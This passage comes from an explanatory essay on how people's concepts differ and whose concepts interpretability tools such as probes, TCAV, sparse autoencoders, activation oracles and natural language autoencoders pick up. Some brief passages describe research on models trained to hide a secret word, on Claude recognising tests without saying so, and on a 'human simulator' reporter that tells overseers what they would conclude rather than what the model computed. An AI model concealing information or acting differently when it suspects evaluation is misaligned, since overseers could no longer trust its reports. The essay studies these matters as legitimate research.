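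Some variants may be so rare that nobody in the sample has them. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest, and Marti and colleagues borrowed one of their formulas. If *n* people form *S* clusters, of which *f*₁ contain one person and *f*₂ contain two, the basic estimate of the total is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

Many clusters with only one person suggest that many more variants remain unseen. For example, if 90 people form ten clusters, four with one person and two with two people, the estimated total is about 14. Marti and colleagues used a version that also counts clusters of three and four people.

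In a second experiment, 16 people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians. Another 1,000 people then answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Each judged two animals or two politicians on 105 adjectives and answered every question twice.

| | Similarity questions | Adjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when asked again | 88% | 86% |
| Clusters for each animal | 5–13 | 6–11 |
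| Clusters for each politician | 9–19 | 6–16 |
| Estimated variants in the population | 5–50 | 6–66 |

In the first experiment, two randomly chosen people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same cluster for the animals and a 13% to 33% chance for the politicians. Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet have measurably different concepts from ours, and that asking more questions would probably reveal more differences.

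They also point out that the numbers of clusters for each word in the two experiments have a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 would mean that the two lists are proportional. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly over the same ranges would also score about 0.9.

### Testing the count

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between different people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62%. They take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree, and *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) repeats this interpretation. But the figure can't be the share of matching answers. If a fraction *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than one half (or 49% for two different people from a sample of 90).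 An average of 33% is therefore impossible, and an average of 50% would require people to split almost evenly on nearly every question, including whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin.

The main text doesn't define the figure. It may be a correlation, or agreement corrected for chance, as in cultural consensus analysis. If it is the latter, two people gave the same answer to about 75% of the questions, with a range of 67% to 81%. People would still agree with themselves noticeably more than with others, but agreement between people would be well above the 50% expected by chance.

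The clusters the model finds also depend on the assumed noise level. Marti and colleagues say that their clusters can't come from noise, because the model allows for people's inconsistency. But they measured inconsistency within a single session, when people may have remembered their answers. If people agreed with themselves only 75% of the time on another day, two people would need to agree on just 23 of the 36 questions, rather than 26, for the model to favour a shared concept. The model would then probably find fewer clusters. A supplement to the paper tests other noise levels, but we can't determine which level is right from repeats within a single session.

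The prior's preference for few clusters is also mild. Before any answers come in, it predicts about five clusters among 90 people and gives only a 1 in 90 chance that they all share one concept. The data can easily outweigh this preference, as they evidently did for the politicians, but five clusters for an animal is no more than the prior alone predicts.

The estimates of 50 or 66 variants are the least reliable. The model assumes that everyone is equally consistent, and Marti and colleagues excluded nobody. A careless participant may resemble no one else and end up in a cluster of one, and the species formula depends heavily on clusters of one. The chance that two people share a cluster is more reliable because it depends mainly on the largest clusters. However, published accounts of the basic result differ. Marti and colleagues put the probability of a single shared concept near zero for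 every word, while Murthy and colleagues, citing the same study, give only a 43% probability of more than one concept for the animals.

### From similarity to extension

Even if the clusters are real, they don't show that people apply the words to different things. One person may think a penguin is more like a whale than a chicken because it swims, while another chooses the chicken because both are birds, yet both would call exactly the same animals penguins. This is especially clear for the politicians. Participants hardly disagreed about which man "Donald Trump" refers to, so their differences over him are in what they believe, value or notice.

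Lupyan, who also worked on the comparison of 41 languages, co-wrote a study in which people who relied more on biological kinds also relied more on kinds when they compared artefacts. This suggests a general habit of thought rather than a special concept of the penguin. Pairs of people with different habits did worse at a game in which one had to convey to the other what they meant.

The adjective questions are closer to what a user might ask a reporter. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. As Marti and colleagues acknowledge, they may have disagreed about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals. Either way, a reporter would need to know what the user means by "graceful" to say whether a seal is graceful, though not to answer "Is that a seal?"

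An earlier experiment, reported in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019), tested extensions directly by having 104 people classify borderline cases of 20 common or political words. They were asked, for example, whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, whether stealing a thief's stolen property is justice or injustice, and whether dusk is day or night. After the least consistent participants were excluded, people gave the same answer to a reworded version of the question 86% of the time. The study's clustering method gave an estimate of about five variants for each word.

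We should be cautious about the estimate of five clusters. About 46 people judged each word, and the prior alone predicts 4.4 clusters for a group of that size. The estimate was also about the same for "sun" as for "freedom", which would be odd if it mainly reflected the words. The answers did have some influence, because the estimate rose only to seven under a different prior that favoured about fifteen clusters. The experiment provides evidence that people draw boundaries in different places. But we can't infer from it how often people would disagree in ordinary use, because Martí and colleagues chose cases likely to divide people, and some questions forced a choice where neither word fits, such as whether classical music is light or dark.

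### Can a definition reveal a person's concept?

If people differ, a developer might ask each user to define her terms. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) tested a similar idea with 125 people, four fifths of them non-native speakers of English. Participants wrote short definitions of nine words: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. They also chose which of two descriptions better matched their own understanding of each word. For "plant", one pair was a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot.

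Durstewitz and Buehler used a language model to turn the definitions and descriptions into points in space, with similar meanings close together. They then predicted that each person would choose the description closer to her own definition. The predictions were correct 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People who faced the same choice again repeated it 89.3% of the time.

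A participant's own definition predicted her choices 63% of the time, only 2.4 percentage points more often than another participant's definition did. According to the published counts, always guessing the more popular description would have been right about 72% of the time. A developer who has labels from many people would therefore do better to follow the majority than to use the definitions.

The choices varied considerably from person to person. The same counts imply that two random participants made the same choice about 64% of the time, compared with 89.3% for one person asked twice, although Durstewitz and Buehler warn that memory may have raised the second figure. Earlier researchers also had trouble linking people's definitions to their judgements, which Hampton (2020), in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts*, called "a disturbing null result". Like the biologists whose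 general statements about behaviour contradicted their answers about cases, people seem unable to put much of what guides them into words, so a developer who wants to know a user's concept should ask about cases.

Like the tree experts' ratings, these choices show which example people find more typical, not what they include.

Definitions of the broad words "plant", "clothing" and "game" varied more than definitions of narrower words in the same categories. This fits the cross-cultural finding that people agree less about broader categories. But definitions of living things were no more alike overall than those of clothes or games. Both patterns are tentative because they are based on only nine words.

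### Abstract words and brain activity

Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults understood 90 words, using their ratings of how the words were related and recordings of their brain activity. On both measures, people differed more for more abstract words. Johns (2024), in *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, estimated word meanings for each of 500 Reddit users from the millions of words that user had posted. Meanings varied considerably between users, and the concreteness of the words explained part of the variation. Durstewitz and Buehler object that people on Reddit write about different topics for different audiences, so they may use a word differently without understanding it differently.

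In *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain*, Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant (2025) scanned 24 people while they listened to the same stories. For each person, they worked out how activity across the brain depended on the meanings of the words. This relationship differed systematically between people, most of all in regions that represent social information. A reviewer whose comments appear in *Open reviews* (2025) praised the method but pointed out that the study didn't connect the differences to behaviour, and asked whether a person's pattern would be the same for different stories.

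Different brain patterns can carry the same categories. In *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations*, decoders trained on one person's brain activity were right 65.5% of the time in a later session with that person. Decoders trained on other people were right only 42.2% of the time, even though everyone shared the same visual categories. In *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy*, Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2026) separated the location of brain activity from the pattern of similarities among responses, and found that representations can become more alike across people even as the maps become more different.

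Some differences in brain activity go with differences in what people report. In *Inferior parietal lobule and early visual areas support elicitation of individualized meanings*, 16 women heard an eight-minute story and then listed words describing what had come to mind. Pairs of women with similar lists also had more similar activity in part of the parietal lobe. But people can have different associations with a word and still apply it to the same things. For a reporter, these studies are mainly a reason to check abstract and social words first.

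### Differences that people do not notice

In the similarity experiment, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They guessed about two thirds on average whether the true number was close to zero or close to 80, and their guesses rose substantially only when agreement was higher than that. In the 2019 experiment, the second most common guess was that everybody would agree.

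Someone with only her own answer to go on can reasonably guess that two thirds of other people agree with her. Her answer is some evidence of what others think, and if she considered every possible split of opinion equally likely beforehand, two thirds is the share she should expect. People in a large majority may even have underestimated how many people agreed with them. But people in a small minority made much the same guess, so they did not realize they were in the minority.

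Martí and colleagues give an example of the confusion this can cause. To a toxicologist, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, however unlikely, so even water is a hazard. After toxicologists labelled coffee a hazard based on studies of mice and cells, a California judge ruled that consumers had to be warned. Martí and colleagues think he probably took "hazard" to mean "dangerous". A reporter that used the toxicologists' concept could have misled him in the same way, since he would have had no reason to ask about a word he thought he understood.

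How often the reporter misleads users depends less on the number of variants of a concept than on how much they differ in practice. Suppose a user shares the reporter's target concept with probability *s*, and otherwise classifies a fraction *d* of cases differently. Even if the reporter translates perfectly, it will mislead users in (1 − *s*)*d* of cases. If half of users have a different concept but it changes the answer in only 2% of cases, the reporter will mislead users in 1% of cases. The experiments give rough estimates of *s*, mostly for similarity judgements, but no good estimate of *d*, which is probably tiny for chairs and large for bookends.

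Developers can't rely on labellers to point out the disputed cases, because someone who doesn't know that their concept is a minority one won't feel unsure. They need to give each case to several people and compare the answers, and a small group can easily miss a disagreement. If one person in five has a concept that changes the answer, five random labellers will be unanimous about a third of the time, and ten will be unanimous about 11% of the time.

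Careless answers can make people who share a concept seem to disagree. If people repeat their own answers 88% of the time, about 6% of answers are slips. Five people with the same concept will then produce at least one odd answer in 28% of cases. Developers should therefore ask the dissenter again, preferably on another day, before concluding that she means something different.

Murthy and colleagues tested whether language models could play many different people, which would be cheaper than studying real ones. They used ten small open models, with random variation and invented personas of different ages, jobs and home towns. None of the models was as diverse as real people in its similarity judgements or in the colours it associated with words. Models with additional training on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than those without it. Today's far more capable models may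 do better, but a developer would have to compare them with real people to find out.

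## Whose concepts interpretability tools look for in models

Murthy and colleagues judged language models by their answers, but a reporter has to read the internal activity behind those answers. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, also examines this activity. It studies activations, the long lists of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. People can't read these lists directly, so every interpretability tool needs a source of human concepts, which may be labelled examples, a fixed list, or the vocabulary of whoever describes the results.

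### Labelled examples

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. Suppose developers want a probe for "secure". They run the SmartVault's predictor on many cases, record the activations *x*, and ask someone to label each case yes or no. They then look for weights *w* and a threshold *t* such that *w* · *x* > *t* in exactly the cases labelled yes. If Alice labels the cases, they get a probe for her concept of "secure".

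If the probe also agrees with Alice about new cases, the activations contain enough information to draw her boundary. They may contain enough to draw other people's boundaries too. Suppose the predictor represents only two facts. Let *a* be 1 if the diamond is in the building and −1 if it isn't, and let *b* be 1 if someone the owner trusts has it and −1 if not. A probe can then match any of four concepts perfectly:

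- Alice's: *a* > 0
- Bob's: *b* > 0
- secure in at least one sense: *a* + *b* > −1
- secure in both senses: *a* + *b* > 1

The predictor doesn't have to use any of these concepts itself. It contains the information needed to form them, and the labels determine how the probe combines that information. A reporter could therefore answer in either person's terms, but developers can't discover whose concept to use by seeing which probe works.

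Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures whether a concept affects a network's output. The usual illustration is whether stripes help an image classifier recognise zebras. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept and some counterexamples, such as random images, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector *v* has length 1, is at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and points towards the examples.
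3. For each input *x* in the class of interest (here, each picture of a zebra), let *f*(*x*) be the activations and *h* the function that turns activations into the network's score for that class. Calculate *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*, which is how fast the score rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept.
4. The TCAV score is the share of those inputs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

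Suppose the vault sounds an alarm when 0.5*a* − *b* is above zero. This happens whenever a thief has the diamond, and the value is higher while he is still in the building, where the guards can catch him. Alice's examples of "secure" give the vector (1, 0), so *S* is always 0.5 and the TCAV score is 100%. Bob's give (0, 1), so *S* is always −1 and the TCAV score is zero. By Alice's examples, security makes this network more likely to sound the alarm, and by Bob's it makes the alarm less likely. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the word "security" beside a score cannot tell whose examples produced it.

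### Fixed lists and the choice of examples

Two other methods from the same period rely on a fixed list of concepts. For each neuron in an image classifier, Network Dissection (2017) finds the listed concept whose labelled image regions best match the regions where the neuron is active. A concept bottleneck model (2020) is trained to predict each listed concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then to identify the species from those predictions alone. Neither method's explanations can include a distinction that isn't on the list.

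Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much such explanations depend on the images researchers use. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two collections of labelled images. When they applied Network Dissection to 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant".

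They also calculated a TCAV vector from each collection for 32 concepts that occur in both. Each vector detected its concept fairly well within its own collection. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The vectors could differ even if everyone agreed on what a dog or a chair is, because the collections contain different pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The cosine may also exaggerate the difference, since two directions can be far apart and still pick out nearly the same images if the activations rarely vary in the ways that would separate them. A better check would be to test whether a vector from one collection can detect the concept in the other.

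Still, the experiment suggests that comparing people's concepts in this way requires them to label the same cases. If Alice's team and Bob's team each collect their own examples of "secure" and get different vectors, the difference may come from the examples rather than the concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the listed concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. All of these were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so the network may well recognise bathrooms in some other way.

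### Naming learned features

Researchers who study today's language models still use probes, but they rarely start from a fixed list of concepts. Many use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions, called features, and represent each activation as a combination of a few of them. The features have no names because training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activations.

A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the usual check, which is how well the name predicts the feature's activity on other text. They point out that a name can pass this check even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature detects.

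Here the human concept is applied last instead of first, but it is still a particular person's or group's concept. Imagine a feature that is active for Siberian elms and box elders but not for American elms or sugar maples. A describer might call it "weed trees". If the model that checks the name uses those words as Chicago's maintenance workers do, it will predict the feature's activity very well from the name. A reader with a different idea of a weed would still misunderstand the name.

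Researchers can test a feature's name more directly by changing the feature. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test works well for "Texas", which everyone applies to the same state. For "secure", the experiment would have to include cases where Alice's and Bob's senses of the word differ, such as the thief who is still in the building, because both senses lead to the same predictions wherever they agree.

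### Tools that answer in sentences

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. In *LatentQA* (2026), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a copy of a language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the original model's activations. They first had OpenAI's o1-preview write thousands of instructions, such as to behave like a pirate. They then gave the original model an instruction followed by an unrelated request, such as a question about the colour of the sky, and recorded its activations. o1-preview also wrote questions and answers about each case. For the pirate, the answer to "What is the model like?" was "Brash and fearless". The decoder learned to give these answers from the activations. Sometimes it was given only the activations for the unrelated request, so that it couldn't simply read off the instruction.

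LatentQA's 16,732 training items reflect o1-preview's idea of what counts as brash. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the decoder's ability to generalise among LatentQA's technical challenges, but even a decoder that generalised perfectly would use words the way o1-preview does.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of more varied material: the LatentQA questions, seven existing datasets recast as yes-or-no questions (such as whether a review is positive), and a task of predicting the text just before or after the place the activations came from. They then tested the decoders on models with secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word that they had learned never to say. The decoder named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.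 On three of four such tasks, it equalled or beat every other method, including those that only question the model.

The answers in these tests don't depend on anyone's concepts, since the secret word either is "moon" or isn't. The tests are therefore a good check on whether the decoder finds hidden information, but they can't show whose sense of "positive" it has learned. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that a decoder may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, much as the human simulator answers from the video. It would then report what a reader of the text would conclude, even if the model had computed a different answer.

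A natural language autoencoder needs no written answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it from two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *R*(*z*). Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖². On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction (*Natural Language Autoencoders*).

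Šekrst and Geld object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. In a simple variation on this objection, the verbalizer swaps the words "jar" and "bottle" everywhere, and the reconstructor reverses the swap before doing its work. The score would be the same. Like Quine's rival translation manuals, the two versions fit all the data used to compute the score.

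Something else has to keep the words close to their ordinary meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. During the main training, they penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from the way of writing it had learned from those summaries. So the meanings come from the model's own English and from Claude's summaries.

Experiments do rule out the possibility that the explanations replace the model's concepts entirely. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Translating explanations into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, which suggests that the meaning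 matters more than the exact wording. But neither result is precise enough to show where the model would draw the line between a jar and a bottle.

| Tool | What training or selection rewards | Where the sense of a word comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Matching the labels | The labellers |
| Named feature | Predicting when the feature is active | The describer and the model that checks the name |
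| LatentQA | Reproducing written answers | o1-preview |
| Activation Oracle | The same answers, dataset labels and nearby text | o1-preview, the datasets' labellers and the writers of the text |
| Natural language autoencoder | Rebuilding the activation | The model's own English and Claude's summaries |

Autoencoders' explanations also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that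 long training can worsen performance on some tests of whether the explanations reveal hidden knowledge or fabrication.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes instead of relying on single claims. This is sensible advice for finding problems to investigate, but it is less helpful for a reporter. Alice and Bob would both agree that the theme is security, but they need to know about a particular case.

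Human concepts can also enter when researchers interpret the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude recognises that it is being tested without mentioning it, so they used an automated grader to decide whether an explanation showed such awareness. Two of the researchers checked 186 of the grader's decisions by hand and agreed with 97%. The grader counted it as awareness when an explanation described a question as in the style of GPQA, a well-known benchmark, but not when one described a question as in the format of an Indian chemistry exam. Other people could reasonably classify these cases differently.

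The awareness measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers made test prompts more or less realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would do the same if the activity represented only how artificial a prompt looks. To tell whether it represents that or a belief about being tested, researchers need cases in which the two differ, such as a real user who writes like a benchmark. In the original results, the grader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. This is a small hint that the measure at least sometimes detects the subject of a conversation instead of a belief about it.

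### Do multilingual models work in English?

Many models are trained mostly on English text, so they might use English speakers' concepts even when answering in other languages. Studies of an older model, Llama-2, seemed to support this. They applied the model's final step, which chooses the next word, to activations from earlier layers and often got English words, even when the model was translating between two other languages.

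Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that the answer depends on the method. They compared three ways of identifying the language of the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The logit lens applies the model's final step directly, as in the earlier studies.
- The tuned lens first adjusts the activations to look more like those of the last layer.
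- The third method ignores words and compares the activations with clusters typical of each language.

In the later layers, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. For the most multilingual models, such as Apertus, all three methods gave English little weight. The tuned lens may understate the role of English, since its adjustment can pull the activations towards the language of the final answer. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method reveals a different aspect of how the model works, and that none identifies a single inner language.

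A clear interpretability result can still leave open whose concepts a model uses. Spanish speakers use *frasco* for many containers that English speakers divide between jars and bottles. If an activation for one of these containers decodes as "jar", the model may be using the English category, or "jar" may be the nearest English word for the Spanish category. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check which other containers produce the same activation.

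### Whether probes for truth and harm transfer

Researchers can also train a probe in one language and test it in another. They usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tests probes for false answers on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Probes trained on English scored between 0.88 and 0.94, and those trained on Hindi scored between 0.94 and 0.99. The Hindi probes had an advantage because Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi ones. The scores for Mistral, one of the three models, are less reliable because fewer than 1% of its Hinglish answers were correct, or at most about 22.

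*CrossHallu* (2026) found that transfer between English and Arabic was good in some models and inconsistent in others. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), detectors trained on English did much worse in other languages, but training on several languages together largely closed the gap.

None of this tests whether people mean the same thing by "true". Singh's labels depended on whether an answer shared enough words with a reference answer. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translated English questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic and kept the original labels. That is reasonable for plain facts, but it assumes that speakers of all four languages would classify every case alike. A probe that transferred perfectly would show that the model represents one set of labels that somebody had already chosen across languages.

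The same assumption matters more for harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harmful requests remained detectable in activations across 23 languages, mostly with scores above 0.85, even where models often failed to refuse them. The harmless requests in that study were obviously harmless, however. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, also used harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They trained probes in English and tested them in nine other languages. The results for one of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B, include these:

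| Language | Obviously harmless requests | Alarmingly worded harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Poor translation probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good by an automatic measure, but the score fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. How the model splits words into pieces may explain part of the difference, though nine languages are too few to be sure.

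On the easy requests, the probe appeared to have learned harmfulness, but it could have relied on superficial differences that happened to correlate with harmfulness. The SmartVault's training data have the same weakness, since the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on scenes that are easy to label. Developers who want to know whether two groups share a concept likewise need cases on which the groups might differ.

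Balani and Panda also translated all their requests from English, so their result concerns how well an English-speaking community's idea of harm carries over to other languages. Someone in a country that forbids alcohol might consider a request for a home-brewing recipe harmful, and a translated test would count her answer as a mistake. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sets out a better comparison, which uses both literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture, and measures whether the two produce the same direction in the model's activations as English does.

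### Concepts missing from an English list

Some concepts would never appear in a translated test. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) cites MaRVL, a collection of images and descriptions for which native speakers chose the concepts. About a quarter of the concepts from a sample of non-Western cultures had no match in WordNet, a large database of English words grouped by meaning.

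Tools that choose their concepts from a WordNet list would miss any concept without an entry there. English speakers may still be able to understand these concepts. Native speakers included foods such as the Indian *vada*, which anyone can learn to recognise. The other three quarters can also cause problems, because a concept and its English match may not cover the same cases. Hershcovich and colleagues note, for example, that the Danish word *kop* may mean either a cup or a mug.

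*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) separates Chinese and Spanish concepts that correspond fully from those that correspond partly and those with no counterpart. The Chinese *guójiā*, for example, can correspond to the Spanish *nación* (nation) or *estado* (state), which aren't interchangeable. Guo and colleagues used such concepts to test models' answers, so the results don't show how the models represent them.

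The same limit applies to a study by Nava Haghighi and colleagues, published in 2025 and described in Stanford's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question*. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard 14 questions. When asked "What is a human?", every chatbot defined humans as biological individuals, although some acknowledged that cultures disagree. Bard described humans as "interconnected beings" only after the researchers mentioned non-Western philosophies.

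The chatbots, now several generations old, clearly had a default. Developers have reason to care about it because users who don't ask for an alternative will get it. But Bard's second answer shows that a model's default output doesn't reliably show what the model has learned. The two definitions might also apply to exactly the same beings, in which case a reporter could answer "Is there a human in the vault?" without choosing between them.

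### Could a model hold several groups' concepts at once?

A language model probably learns how different people classify the same things, because it is trained to predict text. A model that represents how a botanist and a gardener each classify trees can better predict what each will write about a box elder.

Some evidence from inside models supports the same view. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features that are active mainly for one language, mostly in the middle and later layers. Many of these may concern grammar or spelling, so they are weak evidence of different concepts. Studies of truth are more suggestive. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect truth in different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions, though it uses a loose threshold, counting any cosine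 below 0.5 as nearly unrelated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, in some early layers, a probe trained on simple statements classified their negations almost exactly backwards. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles such results by proposing that one model has both general and specialised truth directions. If a model can represent truth differently for different subjects, it can presumably also represent a concept like "jar" differently for different people.

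A good experiment would use photographs of containers. Researchers could show several thousand of them, without any text, to a model that accepts images and record its activations. English speakers would label each photograph as a jar or not, and Spanish speakers would label it as a *frasco* or not. The researchers would train one probe on each set of labels and test both on new photographs, counting only those on which the two groups disagree. The test photographs must be new because a linear probe can almost always fit any labels when there are fewer examples than numbers in each activation, as in Balani and Panda's study.

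If both probes succeeded, the activations would contain enough information for both concepts. As with Alice and Bob, however, the model might represent only the underlying features, such as height, material and neck width. The researchers should therefore train a third probe on an invented category that combines the same features but has no name in any group. If this category is just as easy to detect, the first two results provide little evidence about the model's own concepts.

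Researchers would then need to change the activations. If moving them along the *frasco* direction changed what the model calls a disputed container only in Spanish, and moving them along the *jar* direction changed it only in English, the model would be using two separate concepts. The model might instead form each concept only when it is needed in the conversation, which they could check by repeating the experiment with a question in one language or the other. The ingredients of these concepts would be enough for a reporter, provided it could also learn how each user combines them.

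### Model concepts that match nobody's

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that models may also use distinctions for which no group of people has an adequate concept. Probes, TCAV and similar tools start from human labels, so they are good at finding concepts that models share with people but bad at finding any others.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Every description in a human language is a finite string of symbols, so we could number the descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a model's internal state can vary continuously, it has too many possible properties to number this way, so most of them have no description. The same is true of a cup of tea, so the argument doesn't show that any of these undescribed properties matter. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an open empirical question whether trained models use such properties. They propose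 looking for internal states that researchers can locate reliably and that change a model's behaviour when altered, even if nobody can say what they represent.

An autoencoder score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, but this isn't evidence of concepts foreign to humans, because the remainder could be noise or detail that a short text has no room for. Before researchers decide that a distinction is foreign to humans, they should also show the cases to people from different backgrounds. A team unfamiliar with landscaping might find a feature for trees that tolerate road salt and stay clear of electrical wires, and wrongly conclude that it matched no human concept.

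## Experiments on how experts and laypeople use concept-based explanations

A name for a feature or a probe is useful only if its readers understand it. Researchers have tested this by giving people concept-based explanations and asking them to predict a model's output, correct it or learn from it.

People may like an explanation, or be able to use it, even when it is false in terms of their own concepts. Suppose the reporter tells Bob that the diamond is secure, in Alice's sense, while a thief is carrying it around the building. Bob may like the answer because it is short and clear. After a few weeks with the system, he may even work out that "secure" means "on the premises" and be able to predict every answer it gives. But the answer is still false in the sense Bob meant when he asked. Zhong (2026) likewise warns in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations are produced, that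 two people can take different meanings from the same display, and that only evidence from the recipients can show whether they have understood it.

### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that explanations depend on the choice of labelled images, also ran an experiment with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Each person looked at ten photographs of scenes. Some were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those they could see in each photograph. They then saw a score for each of four kinds of scene, calculated from their ticks, and guessed which kind the model had chosen. The rest saw ten example images for each kind of scene instead of concepts.

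| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct predictions of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

Random guessing would give 25%. The researchers used only photographs for which the official concept labels lead to the model's choice, so anyone who ticked the same concepts as the labellers would have scored 100%. For the concept groups, the last column gives the predictions implied by people's ticks.

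Concepts therefore gave people little or no advantage over examples. A lead of three to five percentage points could easily be chance, since the standard deviations were 22 to 30 points and each of the four groups had about 31 people, assuming they were roughly equal in size.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, whereas earlier methods used 112 to 1,197. They base this limit mainly on participants' preferences. When shown how often explanations of different lengths matched the model, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. No participant had to make predictions using 64 concepts, and predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8.

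Someone who leaves "work surface", one of the paper's concepts for kitchens, unticked may also have overlooked the counter, or may have seen it but not consider it a work surface. The experiment counts both as errors. Oversight probably explains a good part of the errors, since people missed more concepts when the list was longer, and a longer list doesn't change what a word means. The researchers could have measured how many errors were oversights by pointing to the counter and asking again.

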